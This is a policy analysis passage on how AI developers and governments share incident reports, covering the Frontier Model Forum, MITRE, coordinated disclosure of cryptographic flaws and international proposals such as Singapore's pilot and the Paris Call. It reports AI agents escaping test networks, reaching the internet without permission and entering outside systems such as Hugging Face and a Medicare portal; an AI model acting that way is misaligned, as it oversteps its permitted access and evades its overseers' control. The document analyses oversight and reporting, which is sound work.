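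A hospital considering a triage model can use an incident database without knowing what share of all incidents it holds. One well-documented record of a similar model missing patients who needed an interpreter would be enough reason to test for that problem before buying.

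## Confidential sharing between companies

Attackers can read public incident databases too. Suppose the hypothetical agent that copied the hospital's appointment records escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a network gateway that other developers also use. If its developer publishes the flaw before the gateway's maker has fixed it, attackers can use it against all of those developers. If the developer keeps quiet, other companies' agents may escape through it too.

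The developer has to get the information to the people who can act on it and nobody else. The same problem arises with a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or a test result showing which weapon-making steps a model can help with.

### How a restricted exchange works

Cybersecurity teams at different companies have shared information confidentially since the late 1990s, largely through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each of which usually serves one industry. Members sign an agreement on who may join and what they may do with the information they receive.

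An AI exchange could handle the gateway flaw in a similar way. The developer would send in its account, and the exchange's staff would confirm the flaw, remove the names of the developer and the hospital, and label each piece of information. Many exchanges use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What might carry it here |
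|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals the sender addresses | The full escape method, for the gateway maker's engineers |
| Amber | Members and their clients, if they need to know; a stricter version excludes clients | Signs of the same escape to look for in logs |
| Green | The wider professional community, but not the public | Advice to restrict the gateway until a fix is ready |
| Clear | Anyone | A full account, after the fix |

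The labels are a convention with no legal force unless a contract or statute also applies, though a member that improperly forwards an amber warning may lose its membership. Removing names gives limited protection in a small group, because in an exchange with six members each recipient has only five companies to suspect.

The hospital doesn't belong to the exchange, so the exchange's staff have to warn it through a body it already trusts, such as the health sector's ISAC. Their warning has to leave out the escape method but include what the hospital should check.

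### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the best-known information exchange between frontier developers. In March 2025 all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The membership was the same in June 2026, when the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), testified to Congress. xAI signed the White House accord but is not a member of the Forum.

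The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, including who may be behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

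Members may use the information they receive only for purposes related to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine such purposes, including better monitoring, model evaluations and incident planning.

In late May 2026, OpenAI discovered that an agent was reaching the internet without permission, which seems to fit the third category. A warning might have led the other five members to check their own tests. But the agreement is voluntary, and Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents entered in July, was not a member and had no right to a warning.

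The Frontier Model Forum has described the results only in general terms. Its *Progress Update* from February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies.

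These documents don't show how many warnings were sent, which companies sent them, how long they took to arrive or whether they stopped any attacks. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the companies share information often or have each sent only a few files.

The most specific account of the exchange in use, and the least reliable, comes from *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing blog post that cites Bloomberg. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese competitors that were copying their models by training on the models' answers. If this is true, the companies were protecting their own products as well as the public. Such information would be easier than most for rivals to share, so the agreement would be poor evidence that they would also share an embarrassing failure.

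### The US government's channels and MITRE's scheme

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) explains what a company should include when it voluntarily tells the agency about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and how CISA can pass the information on. The playbook depends on people and legal protections, and both soon weakened. FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) recounts that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, dismantled a forum for government and industry in March 2025, and that Congress let the law protecting companies that shared cyber information lapse that September. Days before the lapse, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) warned that the agency had no final plan for automated sharing without the law.

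CISA had not regained a central role by late 2026. In November, Geller (2026) noted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts thought its absence could hinder work with the companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by Homeland Security. It was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), and officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. It does not appear to have opened by early December. IT-ISAC, an existing exchange for technology companies, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the current centres instead.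 IT-ISAC has an interest in that outcome, but a hospital, for example, is more likely to read a warning from an organisation it already knows.

A different body, called Gold Eagle, got started faster. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director. Under the order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws, confirms them, and decides which to fix first. The White House announced it in mid-July. It brings together AI developers, including some that release open models, and providers of essential services, but officials did not name the developers, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).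 Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in other people's software, so a developer whose own agent had escaped would have little reason to turn to it.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has a scheme closer to what that developer needs. AI Incident Sharing, which opened in October 2024, takes reports of attacks on AI systems and other failures, removes identifying details, and shares the results with a trusted group of contributors. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, where it can publish lessons that no longer need protection. Of the four channels, this design does the most to connect private reports with public knowledge. The scheme's effect is hard to judge from outside because the reports are confidential, and frontier developers are not obliged to use it.

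### The cryptography disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it, and they agree on when to tell everyone else. Usually the software's maker can fix it. But when Anthropic and OpenAI, each testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption, there was no single maker to tell, so they told the US government.

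The public heard about it in pieces. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, give most of the sequence:

- On Monday, November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the newer "post-quantum" encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. This was separate research.
- On Wednesday, the NSA called for faster upgrades to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
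- On Thursday, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Monday's research. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms.
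- On Saturday, December 5, the two companies issued a joint statement.

In the statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and the affected algorithms remain unnamed.

Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, because publishing them would have helped attackers far more than it would have helped a bank's IT department. Organisations don't need to understand the flaw to protect themselves. They can move to the new standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

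It is harder to judge whether the algorithm names should have been withheld. A bank that can't upgrade everything at once could use the names to decide where to start, but other researchers could use them to look for the weaknesses. Two companies had already found weaknesses independently, so a third team that knew the names might find them quickly. The companies may have withheld the dates for fear of revealing how fast their models are improving, but without the dates, nobody outside can check whether "promptly" meant one day or two months.

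The gaps in information also let rumours spread. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes, among others, fears that banks were only days or weeks from being exposed. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. The companies could have prevented much of this without revealing anything more than they had by Saturday, when they said that the new standards were safe, that the threat was not immediate and that Monday's paper was unrelated. If they had said so alongside the NSA on Wednesday, the rumours would have had three fewer days to spread.

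### Project Glasswing and the pace of fixes

The cryptography case involved only a few discoveries, but coordinated disclosure is harder when a model can find thousands of flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

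Finding flaws may be quicker than fixing them. Suppose a programme reports 5,000 flaws to the software's maintainers in seven months, and they fix 200 in that time. That is 4% of the total, or about 29 a month, and at that pace fixing the other 4,800 would take about 14 years.

The count might make the problem look worse than it is, because maintainers would have had little time to deal with the newest reports. A count also gives the same weight to a trivial bug and a way into a hospital's network, so the 200 could include most of the dangerous bugs.

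The imbalance between finding flaws and fixing them is unlikely to go away by itself. An AI company can search for flaws with many copies of a model at once, while a person usually has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. If a volunteer who maintains a free program gets 40 reports and each needs a day's work, they have eight weeks of full-time work.

The usual rule for coordinated disclosure is hard to apply when an AI company knows of thousands of unfixed flaws. Security researchers often give a maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publish it, which puts pressure on slow companies. If the AI company followed that rule strictly, it would give attackers a long list of flaws to exploit. If it waited indefinitely, users would keep running software known to be unsafe, and the private list would become a valuable target for theft. It would help more to send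 a tested fix with each report and to report the most dangerous flaws first.

Gold Eagle is supposed to help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had oversold the programme but that it could help with this.

### Why competitors hold back

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from coordinating. Six companies can tell one another that a new jailbreak works on their models, but if they agreed not to release new models before March, a competition authority might call them a cartel, even if their reasons were good. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of its agreement, which probably explains why the permitted uses are so narrow.

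The US government reduced the legal risks of earlier cybersecurity exchanges. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then added an exemption from that law and protection from some lawsuits. The Act covers cyber threats and defences, so it would probably protect a warning about stolen passwords but not a finding that a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

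Companies can't count on the Act lasting, either. Congress revived it after the 2025 lapse, but as of November it was due to expire again on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A company's lawyers will hesitate over a candid message if its legal protection could end in a few weeks. Homeland Security has replaced the forum it dismantled, but without the old liability protections, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports.

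Trade secrets are a bigger problem for AI companies than for most members of the older exchanges. A bank that shares an attacker's internet address reveals almost nothing about its own business. A developer that explains why its agent looked for a way out may have to describe how it trained the agent, which is what its rivals most want to know. The Forum's rules forbid rivals to use that knowledge commercially, but an engineer who has read it can't forget it. Members of such an exchange will therefore probably share jailbreaks far more readily than root-cause analyses.

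Companies in a sharing group can have a financial incentive to free-ride. Suppose a group has six members, and a useful warning costs its sender $50,000 in staff time and saves each of the other five $30,000. The group as a whole gains $100,000, but the sender loses $50,000. If all six members send one warning each, every member gains $100,000. A member that sends nothing while the other five share gains $150,000.

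Older exchanges have charged membership fees, which pay for staff but don't make anyone contribute. MITRE's approach of sharing results with contributors addresses this problem better. The Forum could go further and tell its members how many warnings each had sent, since a company that had sent none in a year would find that awkward in a group of six.

### Who is left out

Critics usually complain that private exchanges protect the companies that need it least. The Forum's six members include some of the richest companies in the world, but a small developer with three security engineers would gain more from a collection of known jailbreaks. People also can't press a company to fix a weakness they have never heard of.

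Knowing about a jailbreak that works on several models is useful to small developers, but criminals could use it too, so opening the exchange to everyone would defeat its purpose. Each new member also makes leaks more likely and companies less willing to report candidly. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to distribute some safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Both would help, but small developers will not benefit soon from a trial that starts with other frontier companies.

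A more serious worry is that private sharing could replace reports to the authorities. The Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs generally suit voluntary channels better than mandatory reports, because broad duties would overwhelm officials with trivial cases and discourage candour. It also wants to avoid rules under which taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report. The concern about volume is fair, but the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and GovAI reached the opposite conclusion about near misses. OpenAI's warnings of May and June 2026 stayed inside the company, and a purely voluntary system would allow that.

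Confidential sharing between companies can coexist with mandatory reporting to a regulator if the law treats an event separately from messages about it. A regulator could agree not to use the message a company sent to its rivals, but still require the company to report the event if it meets the reporting criteria.

The case for secrecy is strongest for methods that attackers could reuse, and it weakens once a fix is widely installed. There is little reason to keep aggregate figures secret. The Forum could, without helping attackers, publish how many warnings its members exchanged each year, how long the warnings took to arrive and how many led to a change.

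## Sharing incidents and good practice between countries

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American companies, but their tests have affected other countries. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and accessed a portal belonging to Australia's Medicare. People in both countries depended on somebody abroad to tell them what had happened.

### Warnings, records and methods

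Countries need different arrangements for sharing warnings about ongoing incidents, records of past incidents, and methods for preventing or detecting incidents.

Suppose the hypothetical agent that escaped on a Saturday night breaks into a hospital in Singapore. At 10 p.m. on Saturday in California, it is already Sunday afternoon in Singapore. The developer or the US government needs to reach someone there who is on duty, can confirm that the call is genuine and can contact the hospital. They don't need to agree first on whether the event is a "serious incident" or a "control incident".

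Agreement on definitions matters much more for records. The invented triage hospital needed a year to see 80 urgent patients who required an interpreter, enough to reveal that the model was missing too many of them. Ten such hospitals in different countries would together see 80 in about five weeks, but they could combine their figures only if they all defined "urgent" and "missed" the same way.

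| | Live warning | Record of a past incident | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Very few | Incident categories, dates and severity | The measure used to show that it works |
| Channel | Secure, and staffed at all hours | Confidential for sensitive details, public for the rest | Usually a public document |
| Trust | The sender must believe that the recipient won't leak or exploit it | The reporter must believe that it won't bring unfair punishment | The recipient must be able to check the evidence |

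Methods are the easiest to share, because a company can describe a good test without admitting that anything went wrong. Governments have made the most progress in sharing methods.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as assessing risks and reporting publicly on what their systems can do. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework through which organisations explain how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers.

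The first version had 39 questions, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They covered seven areas:

- finding and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- publishing what AI systems can and cannot do;
- governance and incident management;
- labelling AI-generated content;
- safety research;
- wider benefits to society.

The framework asks about practices, so a company can describe its procedure for handling incidents without mentioning a single incident.

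OECD's *Inside AI risk management* records that organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and another 31 between June and September 2026. Some may have filed in both years, so the number of organisations may be lower than 56. The later reports used a revised version of the reporting framework, launched in May 2026, which has simpler questions and covers AI agents. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the page where organisations submit reports, now invites companies that only use advanced AI as well as those that develop it.

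### What the answers revealed

An early OECD analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito described the practices of 20 organisations. Bogen and colleagues later reviewed 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Their reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages.

Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find that one described its ethics committee while the other described its tests.

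The answers were also hard to check. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. The organisations described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. This was partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how.

Some frontier developers mainly referred readers to their existing policies, although they could have said the most. Bogen and colleagues warn that companies under heavy public scrutiny may therefore give less detail than others. A linked page can also change after the report is filed, making it hard to tell whether a company's practice has improved.

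Writing a report can help the company itself. For example, its staff may discover that two departments each thought the other was responsible for incidents. But fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework had filed a report, so this benefit didn't persuade every company that knew the framework well.

The revised version combines tick boxes with written answers, which makes the responses easier to count. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported in 2026 build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26, 20 described specific ways to identify the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This wider assessment matters because agents can escape through shared software, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. The other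 18 may have just written short answers, but a government could reasonably ask them whether they assess the whole system.

These figures come from organisations that volunteered, which are probably more careful than those that did not. A ranking might push the weaker ones to improve, but researchers at the University of Tokyo found that participating companies objected to being scored. Companies could instead publish a few comparable numbers, such as how often they run incident drills and how long they take to stop an agent.

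### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI. In November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work fairly well.

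In one joint exercise, Singapore's institute led participants from eight other members in testing whether models' safeguards worked equally well in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to get round the safeguards. An AI judge and human reviewers assessed the answers.

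The safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge did not always agree with the humans. The participants concluded that future tests needed translations that suited the local culture, clearer instructions for reviewers and more thorough checks of the AI judge.

The exercise used five kinds of prompt in ten languages, with only about 120 prompts for each combination. If a model answered 90% of them safely, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how to test than about which language has the weakest safeguards. A country with a small institute can still reuse the method and avoid making the same mistakes with its own translations.

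The G7 ministers commended the revised Hiroshima framework in May 2026 and planned discussions with members of the network on making risk assessments easier to compare. Neither arrangement gives governments a way to warn each other at the weekend about an incident.

### Singapore's pilot

In September 2026 Norway and Finland led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the head of the European Commission initially signed. Among other things, it called on governments to develop "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", but it did not explain how.

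At a follow-up meeting on October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that interested countries run a voluntary pilot as a first step, as AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported. They would agree on incident categories and what information to share, then look for a secure way to collect and exchange reports. They would decide whether to build something larger only after learning what worked.

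Wong's most useful idea is to collect reports from the governments, businesses and other organisations that use AI. Most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, who may never hear what happens in a customer's emergency department. The pilot would also include near misses that existing rules don't require anyone to report. For example, if a nurse overruled a wrong triage label in time, a hospital in another country could learn from the mistake.

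But users can report only what they see. A hospital would not know about an agent that a developer stopped just before it left a test network. The pilot would miss the kind of early warning OpenAI had in May and June 2026 unless developers also took part.

Wong compared the pilot to aviation, where countries study accidents and near misses to improve safety. International rules on accident investigation require the country where an aircraft crashes to notify the countries that registered, designed and built it, and each may send a representative to the investigation. As a voluntary exchange, the pilot would at first give a country no such right if an AI system built elsewhere harmed its citizens.

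Starting with volunteer countries is still sensible. Five countries could test a form and a secure channel in a few months, while 50 might spend that time debating how to define an incident. But the five would learn little if none of them was home to a major frontier developer.

Finland and Norway responded with a joint statement promising an expert-level process among interested countries. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), they gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot had been accepted or would launch. The pilot appears to have still been a proposal in early December.

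### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On November 9, 12 days after Wong's proposal, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories, and said that others could still join. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI.

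Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Singapore, whose prime minister had just proposed the most concrete plan for sharing incidents, is on neither government's list.

The signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These commitments could help with both methods and records.

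The language on incidents is weaker. The signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the next paragraphs they only recognise the value of common categories and timely warnings about serious cyber and control incidents. They also mention "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so a country could decide against a mechanism and still comply.

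The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no reporting deadline, no common limit on risk and no penalty. But a stricter text might have had fewer signatories. The agreement to include control incidents is also a gain, because many reporting laws don't cover them.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Of the four proposals below, it is the only one with a deadline.

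| Proposal | Support | Plan for incidents | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September) | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Governments share reports of serious safety incidents | None | Led to the October meeting |
| Singapore's pilot (October) | Proposed by Singapore | Countries exchange users' reports of failures and near misses | None | No launch announced |
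| Paris Call (November) | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch list | Align categories, share timely information and explore a mechanism | None | Signed, without a mechanism |
| UN proposal (November) | The Secretary-General | Would depend on what countries negotiate | One year | Awaiting agreement between countries |

Governments have reached a global agreement in less than a year before, although that is a short time for one. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention requires a country to tell others about an accident that could spread radiation across its borders.

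Sharing incidents will be harder for AI than for nuclear power, because AI incidents are easier to hide. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident, so governments knew that they could not hide a large release for long. Other countries have no instrument that can detect an AI agent misbehaving inside a company's test network. An AI agreement would therefore need some way to check whether countries and companies were reporting what they knew, and independent oversight could matter most for this.

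One advantage of the UN over a smaller group is that China and the US are both members. A declaration like the Paris one can get agreement from countries that already want to cooperate, but most frontier developers are in the two countries that did not sign in Paris. A sensible plan would use a small pilot to work out the form and channel for sharing incidents, then bring the results to the UN.

### Passing a report to another regulator

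Regulators usually have to keep companies' reports confidential, so they need legal permission to share them with other countries. The EU has the clearest rules for this. If a national authority finds that a high-risk AI system breaks the law and that the problem extends beyond its own country, it must tell the European Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered the company to do.

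Suppose a triage system contributes to a patient's death in Berlin, and hospitals in Madrid use the same system. The German authority must notify the European Commission of the death, but its specific duty to inform Spain depends on what its evaluation finds. A prompt warning to the Spanish authorities would be more useful than a complete explanation six months later. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the EU time to arrange for such warnings. The Commission is also seeking to align its reporting rules with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework, which would make the reports easier to combine.

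The AI Act also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The governments still have to negotiate that arrangement. Without one, a regulator in Singapore has no right under the Act to receive the Berlin report.

California's SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among those that may receive a developer's report. If a Californian company's AI agent broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Berlin, the state could send the report to the US federal government, but the law would not require the federal government to pass it on to Germany. The Federal Trade Commission has separate powers to share investigative material with foreign agencies, but these are mainly for fraud and deception, so they would cover only some AI cases.

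Two existing routes avoid much of this difficulty. Security agencies can use their own classified channels, as the US did when it told Britain about the encryption weaknesses. These channels are fast, but a health regulator may never see what passes through them. Friendly countries can also cooperate in pairs. In November 2026 the UK and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI, including security (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Agreements like this are easier to reach than global ones, but each new pair of countries has to negotiate its own.

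The company can also tell the foreign regulator directly, as OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face. Regulators could make this routine by asking on their forms for permission to share the report with named counterparts abroad. Agreeing would save some paperwork for a company that doesn't mind those regulators seeing the report, and a company that does mind would have to refuse explicitly.

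China and Western governments appear to have no regular exchange of AI incident reports. China belongs to neither the institutes' network nor the Paris Call. Its data security law also requires organisations to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies. A Chinese developer might therefore be unable to hand over its logs quickly, even if it wanted to.

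Countries could share more limited information through existing cybersecurity channels. China's national cybersecurity response team has long belonged to an Asia-Pacific group of such teams, alongside counterparts from Japan, Australia and Singapore. It could send those contacts the address of a computer that an escaped agent was attacking, without explaining how a Chinese company had trained the agent. That would be enough for an urgent warning and would require far less trust than a joint investigation.

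### Whether sharing has changed anything

There is no publicly known case of a country changing its practice because another government sent it a report of an AI incident. Britain's response to the encryption warning comes closest. But that warning was about weaknesses that AI had found, not an AI system that had caused harm or broken its limits, and Britain was already moving to safer encryption.

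The incidents of 2026 influenced officials abroad. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and several governments cited agents' unauthorised access to outside systems when they signed the September call. However, those officials were responding to public accounts and to what the companies told them, so their actions owed more to disclosure than to any exchange between governments.

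Countries have a better record of sharing methods than of sharing incidents. The joint language test gave institutes in several countries specific lessons for their next tests, though it is unclear how many have applied them. The Hiroshima reports let companies copy one another's practices, but Bogen and colleagues could not clearly link the reports to safer systems.

Governments may keep some successes secret. If a warning from Tokyo led a hospital in Toronto to disconnect an AI agent, both governments might prefer not to reveal it. An exchange could still publish how many warnings it had passed between countries, how many hours they took to arrive and how many recipients had made changes in response. The US accident board already tracks whether airlines and regulators follow its recommendations, and Singapore's pilot project could do the same from its first report.
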